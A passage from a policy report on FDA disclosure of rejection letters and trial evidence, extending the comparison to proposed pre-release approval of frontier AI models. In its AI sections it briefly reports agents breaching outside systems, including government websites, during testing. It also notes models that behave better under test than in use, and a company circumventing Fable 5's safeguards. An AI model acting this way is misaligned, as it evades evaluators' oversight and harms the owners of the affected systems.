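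Turow questioned whether informing investors was part of the FDA's job. She expected small companies to suffer most, because a single rejection can decide whether they survive, and shareholders could use the letters in lawsuits. But she agreed that developers would learn from the letters. Former FDA reviewers had told her they were tired of giving the same advice to one applicant after another.

Publication may also change the letters. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expected it to change how companies write their applications and how the FDA writes its letters, and thought everyone would adapt within two years. If reviewers become more guarded, the letters could become less useful to both the public and the companies.

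It is unclear whether the secrecy had protected anything important. Dickos and Butler reported in late April 2026 that the wave of lawsuits some had expected had not arrived. But the FDA had been publishing the letters for less than a year, which was too short to show whether companies were investing less in research as a result.

### Two pauses

The FDA stopped publishing letters in April 2026 without announcing it. The last letter before the gap concerned an AbbVie product that the agency had rejected on 22 April, two days after Covington filed its petition. Fierce Biotech reported on 8 July that the FDA's parent department had confirmed a temporary pause. Makary, the policy's main supporter, had left the agency in May.

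Two days after that report, the FDA posted another batch. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026) counted 16. Most of the letters cited problems with product quality or manufacturing facilities. An FDA spokesperson then told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over and that the agency had been strengthening its redaction procedures.

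The FDA restated its commitment on 2 October, when it put CRLs first in its plan *FDA's Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). The agency had until 17 October to give the petition at least a tentative reply. On 12 November Liu reported that the FDA again appeared to have paused the releases. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to be keeping its promise of prompt publication. Outsiders cannot be sure, because a gap in the database could result from a new policy or a delay in redaction, and during the first pause the agency took more than two months to say which.

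In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, argued that the debate over transparency and trade secrets had obscured the questions of who would redact the letters and how long it would take. He raised AI-assisted redaction as a possible remedy. Faster redaction would answer Gottlieb's concern, but it would not give the FDA the legal authority to publish.

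### The planned rule

Press reports disagree about whether the FDA has proposed a rule to supply that authority. Fierce Biotech wrote in July 2026 that it had. But the government's regulatory agenda, published that month, listed the rule as one the FDA planned to propose in October, so the FDA had not yet proposed it in July. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) also described the proposal as still to come. The October date is not good evidence that a proposal followed, because agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years, as Eglovitch noted.

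The planned rule would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the FDA commissioner to release CRLs and the "not approvable" letters that the agency sends to device companies. Because that discretion would also let a commissioner withhold letters, the rule could make the releases lawful without guaranteeing them.

The FDA also referred to a "good cause finding" for the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for good cause, so the FDA may have wanted to keep that faster route open. Taking it would invite the same complaint about process that Covington and Temkin had already made.

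Even a rule might not be enough, because under *Chrysler v. Brown* it would need authority from Congress. In April 2026 Makary asked Congress to say explicitly that the agency may release information in CRLs about deficiencies in safety and effectiveness data. Congress could do so when it renews the law on drug user fees, which it must do by the end of September 2027. Morrison expects the letters to be contentious in the renewal debate.

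### Putting disclosure in the law

The FDA's action packages on approved drugs also contain frank criticism of companies' evidence. But Congress requires the FDA to publish the packages, so the agency does not need to defend the practice each time a company objects, and a new commissioner cannot end it alone. The law has not prevented delays, but it sets deadlines that outsiders can hold the agency to.

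The history of the FDA's rejection letters suggests that anyone designing a new approval system should write the disclosure rules into the law that creates it. By 2025, companies had been applying to the FDA for decades expecting that rejections would stay private. They could argue that they had relied on this, and the FDA had to work around laws and regulations that favored confidentiality. If the original law requires the regulator to publish its refusals, applicants know this before they apply.

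The law would also have to settle the details that caused trouble at the FDA, including whether the regulator may reveal that an application exists, how soon it must publish a refusal, how long the applicant has to object, and who pays for redaction. The law should require publication, with narrow exceptions, because merely allowing it would leave the decision to whoever runs the agency.

A legislature creating an approval system for frontier AI models could do this more easily than Congress now can for drugs, because no developer would yet have applied under a promise of secrecy. That advantage would shrink once the regulator began accepting confidential safety cases.

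## What have outsiders found when they could read the evidence?

Outsiders who have read the evidence behind approved drugs have mostly found that doctors knew much less than the FDA did. They have seldom found a clear mistake in an FDA decision. Three of the best-known examples concern antidepressants, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and the flu drug oseltamivir. In all three, researchers got access only after approval, so these cases do not show what outsiders could contribute while the FDA was still deciding.

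Some discrepancies that outsiders uncover arise because the FDA misread evidence it had. In other cases the agency read the evidence correctly, but the public saw only a flattering selection of it. Outsiders and the FDA may also agree on the numbers but disagree about how much risk or uncertainty to accept. Critics often treat any discrepancy as a failure of the FDA's review, but only a misreading would show that a closed review misses things an open one would catch.

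### Antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The trials had 12,564 patients. Turner had worked as a medical reviewer at the FDA. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

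The FDA's files made a good benchmark because they include the unfavourable trials and because companies must tell the agency in advance how they will measure each result. The researchers searched for a published article on each trial and wrote to the company when they found none.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
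|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94 percent), while the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51 percent). Eleven articles reported success in trials the FDA had not judged positive. In each of those trials, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

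The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's advantage over placebo as an effect size, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. The exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs.

These findings do not show that the FDA should have rejected the drugs, since each one beat placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials. The study compared what the FDA knew with what doctors could find out. It could not have detected errors in the FDA's judgments of the trials, because it treated those judgments as correct. People can disagree about whether an effect size of 0.31 is worth the side effects, but doctors who relied on journals were weighing those side effects against an inflated benefit.

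Even the FDA files that reached the public had gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the agency for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The files they received left out the average improvement in nine trials that had found no significant benefit. They found the missing figures for four of the nine on a website run by the drug company GSK.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47 percent of the negative trials accurately, up from 11 percent for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Most of the remaining problem came from vilazodone, for which journals published both positive trials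 and none of the five negative ones.

Between the two groups of drugs, journals and regulators had begun to require companies to register trials, and a 2007 law had required companies to report results and the FDA to post its reviews online. These changes probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and the study covered only 30 newer trials.

### Rosiglitazone

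In 1999, the FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The original trials were too small to show whether it affected heart disease, which causes most deaths among people with diabetes.

Outsiders could study rosiglitazone's heart risks because of an unrelated lawsuit. According to Medical Xpress (2010), a 2004 court settlement in New York required GSK to post its trial results on a public website. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, 35 of them found through GSK's website. Of those 35, 26 had never appeared in a journal.

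Patients on rosiglitazone had 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack than patients in the comparison groups, with a plausible range from 3 to 98 percent. Their odds of dying from heart disease were 64 percent higher, but that result could have been due to chance.

The finding rested on only 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients in control groups. Dividing these totals gives a slightly lower rate for the drug, 0.55 percent against 0.59 percent. The increase in heart attacks appears when comparing each trial's patients on the drug with that trial's own control group. This method is sounder because the trials differed in their patients' risk and in the share who took the drug. But an effect that depends this much on the method of calculation needs confirmation. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that they could not see how the trials had defined a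 heart attack, that most trials had no central panel to check the cases, and that they had only summaries to work from. They pointed out that GSK and the FDA held much more detailed data.

The FDA had already seen a similar result. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA commissioner, told a House committee in June 2007 that GSK had submitted its own pooled analysis to the agency in August 2006. That analysis also covered 42 trials, many of them the same ones, and found a 31 percent higher risk of reduced blood flow to the heart. GSK submitted a second study at the same time, which used insurance claims for 33,363 patients and found no increase.

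The FDA did not discuss either study publicly until 21 May 2007, the day Nissen and Wolski's article appeared. Von Eschenbach said that the two results conflicted, that FDA scientists thought GSK had combined the trials badly, and that the agency was redoing the analysis. He also worried that frightened patients would stop treating their diabetes. Doctors did have some warning, because since April 2006 the drug's label had mentioned a possible increase in heart attacks, based on a smaller trial.

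The FDA then acted in several steps:

- In July 2007 an advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. Science News' *Debate Renewed* (2007) reported that the committee still wanted it to stay on the market.
- Later in 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about reduced blood flow to the heart.
- In 2010 it restricted who could receive the drug. European regulators suspended sales altogether.
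- In 2013 it lifted most of the restrictions. It said new data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, as American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reported. According to FDA (2015), it ended the last special safety programme for the drug two years later.

The FDA's reversal relied on RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that GSK had run for European regulators. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that, over five and a half years, patients on rosiglitazone were no more likely than the others to be hospitalized for heart problems or die from them. There were too few heart attacks to determine whether the drug raised the risk of heart attack specifically.

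The dispute has continued. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) is an analysis by a group that obtained data on individual patients. According to a summary by the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, it linked the drug to higher cardiovascular risk, especially heart failure. It also found an increase in heart attacks, but the increase was smaller when the group added trials with only summary data.

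It is therefore hard to say that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug in 1999 or to keep it on sale. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that analyses of rare events can give quite different answers depending on which reasonable method is used. But the agency left doctors uninformed for nine months about a possible danger it was studying. Its reasons for waiting were serious, but it could have published GSK's two conflicting studies together and explained why it trusted neither. The FDA said it had been planning an advisory committee meeting before the article appeared, so the article may have hastened the public debate without being its only cause.

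### Oseltamivir

The dispute over oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, was about whether it does more than shorten the flu. The FDA approved it in 1999. Governments later stockpiled it for a pandemic, and by 2009 the United States held nearly $1.5 billion worth. Much of the official enthusiasm for the drug came from a 2003 analysis of ten company trials, which concluded that it reduced complications and hospital admissions. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, journals had published only two of the ten trials.

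The FDA reviewed the same trials and required the label to say that Roche had not shown a reduction in complications. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes this decision and how the agency cited the company for claiming otherwise. But the FDA's parent department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) kept making the larger claims, and the FDA never publicly challenged the other American agencies. The FDA and the EMA had reached different conclusions about the same drug in closed reviews, and nobody outside could check which was right.

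Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They wanted the clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators about each trial. In December 2009 Roche promised full reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It sent only parts of them, about 3,200 pages.

Over the next two years, Roche gave several reasons for not sending the rest. It said that the Cochrane team lacked independence and already had all the detail it needed, and that reviewing such data was a job for regulators. Before making the promise, Roche had turned down a request because it might conflict with another research group's analysis. It had also offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the team from revealing that the agreement existed. The researchers refused to sign it.

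They had more success with the EMA, which released tens of thousands of pages in 2011. They also found that the EMA did not hold full reports for at least 15 oseltamivir trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. This is the clearest weakness in a closed review among the three cases, though the review was Europe's and not the FDA's. The complete reports arrived in late 2013, after a four-year campaign with the editors of the medical journal BMJ, according to MDedge's *Convincing evidence of benefit lacking despite stockpiling*.

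Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, used 107 study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, totaling more than 160,000 pages. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It also caused nausea and vomiting. The trials did not establish whether it prevented pneumonia, because they had no set criteria for diagnosing it.

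The review largely supported the FDA's cautious label, and outsiders found no error in the agency's decision. The label had always been public, but other officials had ignored it, and secrecy over the trial reports made it harder to prove those officials wrong.

Some of the disagreement was about which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone who had taken the drug for flu symptoms, including people who turned out not to have flu. Its critics preferred to count only patients with a confirmed infection. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, paid for by Roche, which also found that symptoms ended about a day sooner, but only in infected patients. The Cochrane approach suits a doctor who must prescribe before a test result arrives, while the other shows more about what the drug does to the virus. Access to the reports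 let both sides argue from nearly the same data.

### What it costs to open a file

In 2021 a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked the FDA for its file on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The group included scientists who doubted the FDA's decision, and it sued when the agency would not process the request ahead of others. The agency estimated the file at about 329,000 pages in its *Defendant's Reply Brief in Advance of Scheduling Conference* (2021) and offered to release more than 12,000 pages by the end of January 2022 and at least 500 a month after that.

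At that minimum, the release would have taken more than 50 years. Social media users claimed that the FDA had asked to hide the data until 2076. Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021) corrected this, explaining that the FDA had proposed a processing rate and that 2076 was when it would finish at that rate. The FDA called the 500 pages "a floor, not a ceiling". It also argued that it had already posted about 700 pages on the vaccine, including its own clinical review, and that faster work for one group would mean longer waits for everyone else.

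In January 2022 Judge Mark Pittman ordered the FDA to produce 55,000 pages a month, 110 times the agency's minimum. According to his later order in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2023), the file turned out to hold 1.2 million pages, and the FDA had produced 64 percent of them by May 2023. The plaintiff group had also requested the files on Moderna's vaccine for adults and Pfizer's for adolescents. The FDA's proposed schedule for those would have taken at least 23.5 years, and Pittman ordered it to finish in about two. He relied partly on the FDA's own disclosure rule for biological products, which is more open than its rule for drugs.

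Releasing the records had a modest cost. ASCP's *FDA Asks Federal Judge To Throw Out Public Records Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the FDA asked the court to dismiss the first case in October 2024, saying it had spent more than $3.5 million producing more than 1 million documents. If each person who checked the records cost $150,000 a year, that would pay for eight people for almost three years. The $3.5 million is about a quarter of 1 percent of the drug user fees the FDA collected in fiscal 2025. Most files should cost less to release, because Pfizer's vaccine trial was unusually large.

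The FDA had more trouble finding trained staff than money. The Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025) summarises a ruling in another case, over a request for records on vaccine safety studies. The government told the court that the FDA faced requests for about 5.7 million pages of vaccine records and had been producing 90,000 to 180,000 pages a month since July 2023, while losing staff. The judge agreed to pause the case for another six months. KFF Health News reported that the government's cuts to the FDA's records staff had spared the people working on the Texas lawsuits.

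When access depends on lawsuits, FDA staff work on the requests of whoever wins in court. The FDA also starts redacting only after a request arrives, using a file that nobody prepared for publication. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring each company to submit a redacted copy with its application. It would still have to check the redactions, since companies have reason to remove too much.

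### Europe and Canada

The EMA and Health Canada already ask companies to do much of this work. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the EMA publishes the clinical reports in an application after deciding on it, including when the agency refuses the drug or the company withdraws the application. The company proposes and justifies redactions, and the agency checks them. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, but made an exception for COVID-19 products. It restarted in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contain a new active substance.

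Under regulations Canada adopted in 2019, most clinical information about a drug or higher-risk device stops being confidential once Health Canada makes its final decision, whether or not it approves the product. Companies prepare the redacted documents there too, and neither agency routinely publishes individual patients' records. The FDA, by contrast, withholds most of a drug company's reports for years after approval.

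Full clinical study reports contain much more information than trial registries or journal articles. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a study by IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments for the health system. IQWiG checked trials in 16 assessments for 12 items that a reader needs, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what side effects they saw. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of items, compared with 51 percent for registry entries and 46 percent for journal articles.

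Few people read these reports, at least in the early years, partly because the reports are long and many researchers had never heard of them. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review mainly on regulatory documents. But a small readership can still be useful if it includes bodies like IQWiG, whose assessments influence what doctors prescribe and what insurers pay for. The number of downloads would therefore be a poor measure of the policy's value.

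Companies that oppose disclosure predict that it will discourage applications or research. Counting European applications would not test this well, because few companies would give up a market that size to protect their trial reports. The pandemic also complicates a comparison with the EMA's pause in disclosure between 2018 and 2023, because the two overlapped.

Canada is a better place to look for deterrence because it is a smaller market, where a company that disliked the rules could apply late or stay away, and because the rules have a clear starting date. Researchers could measure how long companies waited to apply in Canada after applying in the United States, and compare the waits before and after the rules began in 2019. A longer wait after 2019 for the products the rules covered would be evidence of deterrence.

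### Reading the evidence before a decision

In all these examples, outsiders saw the evidence after the decision, so none of them tests whether public comment beforehand would improve approvals. The closest comparison is an advisory committee meeting, such as the one on aducanumab. Outsiders can read part of the evidence before the FDA decides, but nobody has shown that their comments change the decision.

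Timing would be a serious problem for a comment period, which might last a month or two. The Cochrane team spent years obtaining and reading its reports, and Nissen and Wolski published eight years after rosiglitazone's approval. Even at the 55,000 pages a month that Judge Pittman ordered, the FDA would have needed about 22 months to release Pfizer's file, more than twice as long as a standard review.

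Shorter documents would be more practical. In December 2021 the FDA released Pfizer's clinical overview and summaries of effectiveness and safety, which together came to about 860 pages. A team of specialists could read that much within a comment period.

Outside comments on the antidepressants would have told the FDA little, because it already knew about the failed trials, although publishing the summaries would have helped doctors. Outside comments on rosiglitazone in 1999 would probably have missed the heart problem, because the file the FDA's advisers received that year included only 5 of the 42 trials that Nissen and Wolski later combined.

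Outside readers could have helped most with oseltamivir, if they had seen the trial protocols before the trials began. They could have noticed that the protocols did not define pneumonia, and Roche could still have added a definition. By the time Roche applied for approval, the trials were over and outside comments could not have fixed the problem.

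## Who wants FDA-style approval for frontier AI, and how open would it be?

Researchers have proposed an FDA for AI since at least 2016, and in December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Supporters of such a system have mostly discussed what to test and who should do the testing. Few have said whether the public could see an application, read the regulator's reasons or comment before a decision.

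### Where the idea came from

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes several early versions of the idea. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt compared complex drugs to black-box algorithms and thought the FDA's past crises resembled those that dangerous algorithms could cause. In a January 2022 poll, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

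In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke those licences. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime".

Later that year Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop published *Safe Before Sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The paper drew lessons from the FDA for regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products run on. Other scholars have cited it for the points that a regulator may need to approve what the companies deploying a model do with it, as well as what its developer does, and that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

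### Why AI fits the model badly

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison more closely in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a Harvard professor, wrote a history of drug regulation at the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

The tests and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Even a profitable firm has reason to behave well, because its future income depends on products the regulator has not yet approved.

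With drugs, the regulator can identify the molecule and the company responsible for it. It knows most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and large trials let it estimate how often they happen. Companies can't easily hide a trial, and insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved product. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions:

- Developers and their customers can change a model after its release, by training it further or building it into other software. It is hard to say when it has become a new product that needs its own approval.
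- The companies that deploy a model may not be the ones that trained it, and may lack the expertise and information to test it properly.
- Nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, and nobody has imagined others. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws tend to try scenarios that people have already thought of. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.
- Regulators see little of what happens inside AI companies. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.
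- A failed drug sits on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

A model can also do harm while its developer is still testing it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which their AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. A regulator that reviewed models only at release would have acted too late to prevent these breaches.

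Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they do not call approval impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and under the 1906 law the government could act only against drugs already on the market. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules first, such as registration, incident reports and more standardised tests, though they acknowledge that a severe enough accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

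### Staged approval

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how an approval system could work, starting before the model exists. It borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power must first get permission. It tells the regulator about the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and the safety and security measures the two sides have agreed.
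2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "model deployment card", which sets the conditions for using the model and the safety measures that must continue.

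The second step resembles the written agreements on trial design that the FDA makes with drug sponsors. In both systems, the regulator and the company settle much of what will count as proof before the evidence exists. A comment period at the end would come after that discussion. Outsiders could help most while the list of requirements is still being decided, just as outside readers could have helped most with the flu drug oseltamivir before its trials began.

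Salvador acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for each. Companies might also use a model internally without permission, and computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications of AI, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective. For the general-purpose models underlying those applications, it suggests that financial rules on systemic risk may be a better guide.

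The institute most admires the FDA for the information it produces. Drug companies had to find out how their products worked in order to sell them, and AI developers have no comparable obligation. The institute also praises the FDA's use of expert panels and describes companies submitting "troves of internal documentation which the FDA reformats for the public". This description is generous, since the FDA withholds much of a company's file.

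The institute also warns against copying the FDA's funding model. Companies pay user fees that fund reviews, but the FDA has to account to those companies for its budget.

### What happened to the idea after 2024

In its 2024 report, AI Now called mandatory review before release "a distant prospect". Interest had moved to a lighter approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, even as the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

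These laws and the FDA's system differ in what they make public and when. A published safety framework describes how a company says it manages risk, but it does not require a regulator to judge a particular model, which is the central step in an FDA approval.

### The White House tries both

The idea of an FDA for AI returned in spring 2026, largely because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order under which companies would release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

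The White House soon softened this. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The order that followed on 2 June set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026) that the order's text rules out interpreting the process as vetting or licensing before release.

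Ten days later the government used its export control powers to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not enforce that rule without shutting the models down for everyone, so it shut them down.

According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the government acted after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal headline that attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Those officials had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations of the model. Anthropic said it had tested the model with the government and been assured it was safe.

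The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after private talks with Anthropic. Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that send requests to a weaker model more often. The administration did not explain its decision or say which changes had made the model safe enough. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

Londoño calls this "a licensing system in disguise". The procedure was more closed than the FDA's. When the FDA refused to approve Vanda's jet lag drug, the company received written reasons and could challenge the refusal in court. In Anthropic's case, the public learned from the press why the government had acted, and no official report of an expert evaluation appeared.

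### Calls for binding review

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

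Others wanted legal requirements. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supported independent monitors inside AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluations and binding standards set by the government. They wanted the evaluations to be "transparent", but did not ask for an approval requirement. One signatory was Public Citizen, which has repeatedly sued the FDA to obtain its files.

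In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For comparison, the FDA can take 60 days just to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review.

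By early December, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues describe as full licensing. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private auditors called independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

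The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency powers would start almost immediately.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under that version, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objected that it did not require anyone to decide before release whether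 to block a model.

### What the public would see

The table compares the FDA's drug approvals with three proposals for approving AI models. "Silent" means that the source does not address the point.

| System | Is a pending application secret? | Must outside experts take part? | Would the regulator publish its reasons? | Could the public comment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Yes, unless already public | No, but the FDA must explain why it did not consult a committee on a drug with a new active ingredient | Yes after approval, usually not after a rejection | Only through an advisory committee or a petition |
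| *Certified Safe*, executive summary | Silent | Silent | Silent, apart from a card setting conditions for use | Silent |
| Sexton's mandatory vetting | Silent | Other federal agencies, and possibly private auditors | Evaluations "as transparent as practicable" | Silent |
| MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it | Silent | Private auditors do the testing | Silent | Silent |

The entries for *Certified Safe* and the MONITOR Act are based on summaries, and the full texts may answer more of these questions. Carpenter and Ezell assess the idea without proposing their own scheme, and they do not discuss any of the four questions. They consider what the regulator could see, but not what anyone else could see.

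Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, comes closest to committing to openness. He wants the public to understand how the regulator reaches its decisions, but he also wants the regulator to consult intelligence agencies, whose classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release. The FDA withholds information mostly to protect companies. An AI regulator could also do so for national security, and a phrase like "as practicable" would let it decide how much to withhold.

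Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but thinks a system created by Congress would be more open than the White House's. He writes that it would have to give public reasons for its decisions and allow scientific critique and appeal. The FDA's history does not support this as a general rule, since Congress did not require the agency to post its reviews online until 2007. A licensing law would not automatically bring a comment period either, so Congress would have to write each of these protections into the bill.

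### Delay

Critics most often object that approval would be too slow. Daniel Castro raises this objection in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He notes that companies develop models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Out of Control, a newsletter that opposes AI licensing, gives the heart drug propranolol as an example of harmful delay. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but not for deaths that earlier approval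 would have prevented.

The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. This exaggerates the regulator's part, because the 10 to 15 years start at the drug's discovery. The FDA's own review takes a median of 8 to 12 months, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval is the experiments beforehand. The objection still holds, though, because a review of 8 to 12 months would take up at least half the life of a model that lasts 15 months, and possibly all the life of one that lasts 10.

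In response, Sexton would limit how long a decision to block a model can last and make it reversible. He would also have models released in stages, starting with the people who defend critical infrastructure. Staged release would let some users benefit during the review, though the developer would still lose sales.

Speed also depends on staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million. The FDA collects almost a hundred times as much in drug user fees alone. An OpenAI blueprint includes a review before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that this requirement would have force only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Sexton wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $100 million a year.

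### Political favouritism

Castro argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions become political. He writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could have held up all of the company's releases. The Fable 5 directive, issued after his article appeared, confirmed much of his concern.

Londoño, a critic of approval, says that episode shows how much damage officials can do when they control releases. Sexton, a supporter, thinks the government already has a veto and that a law should set out how to use it. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 and faced no such order. Londoño's position is fairly close to Sexton's, since he also asks Congress for a system with clear criteria and limits on officials, but his would leave more to industry.

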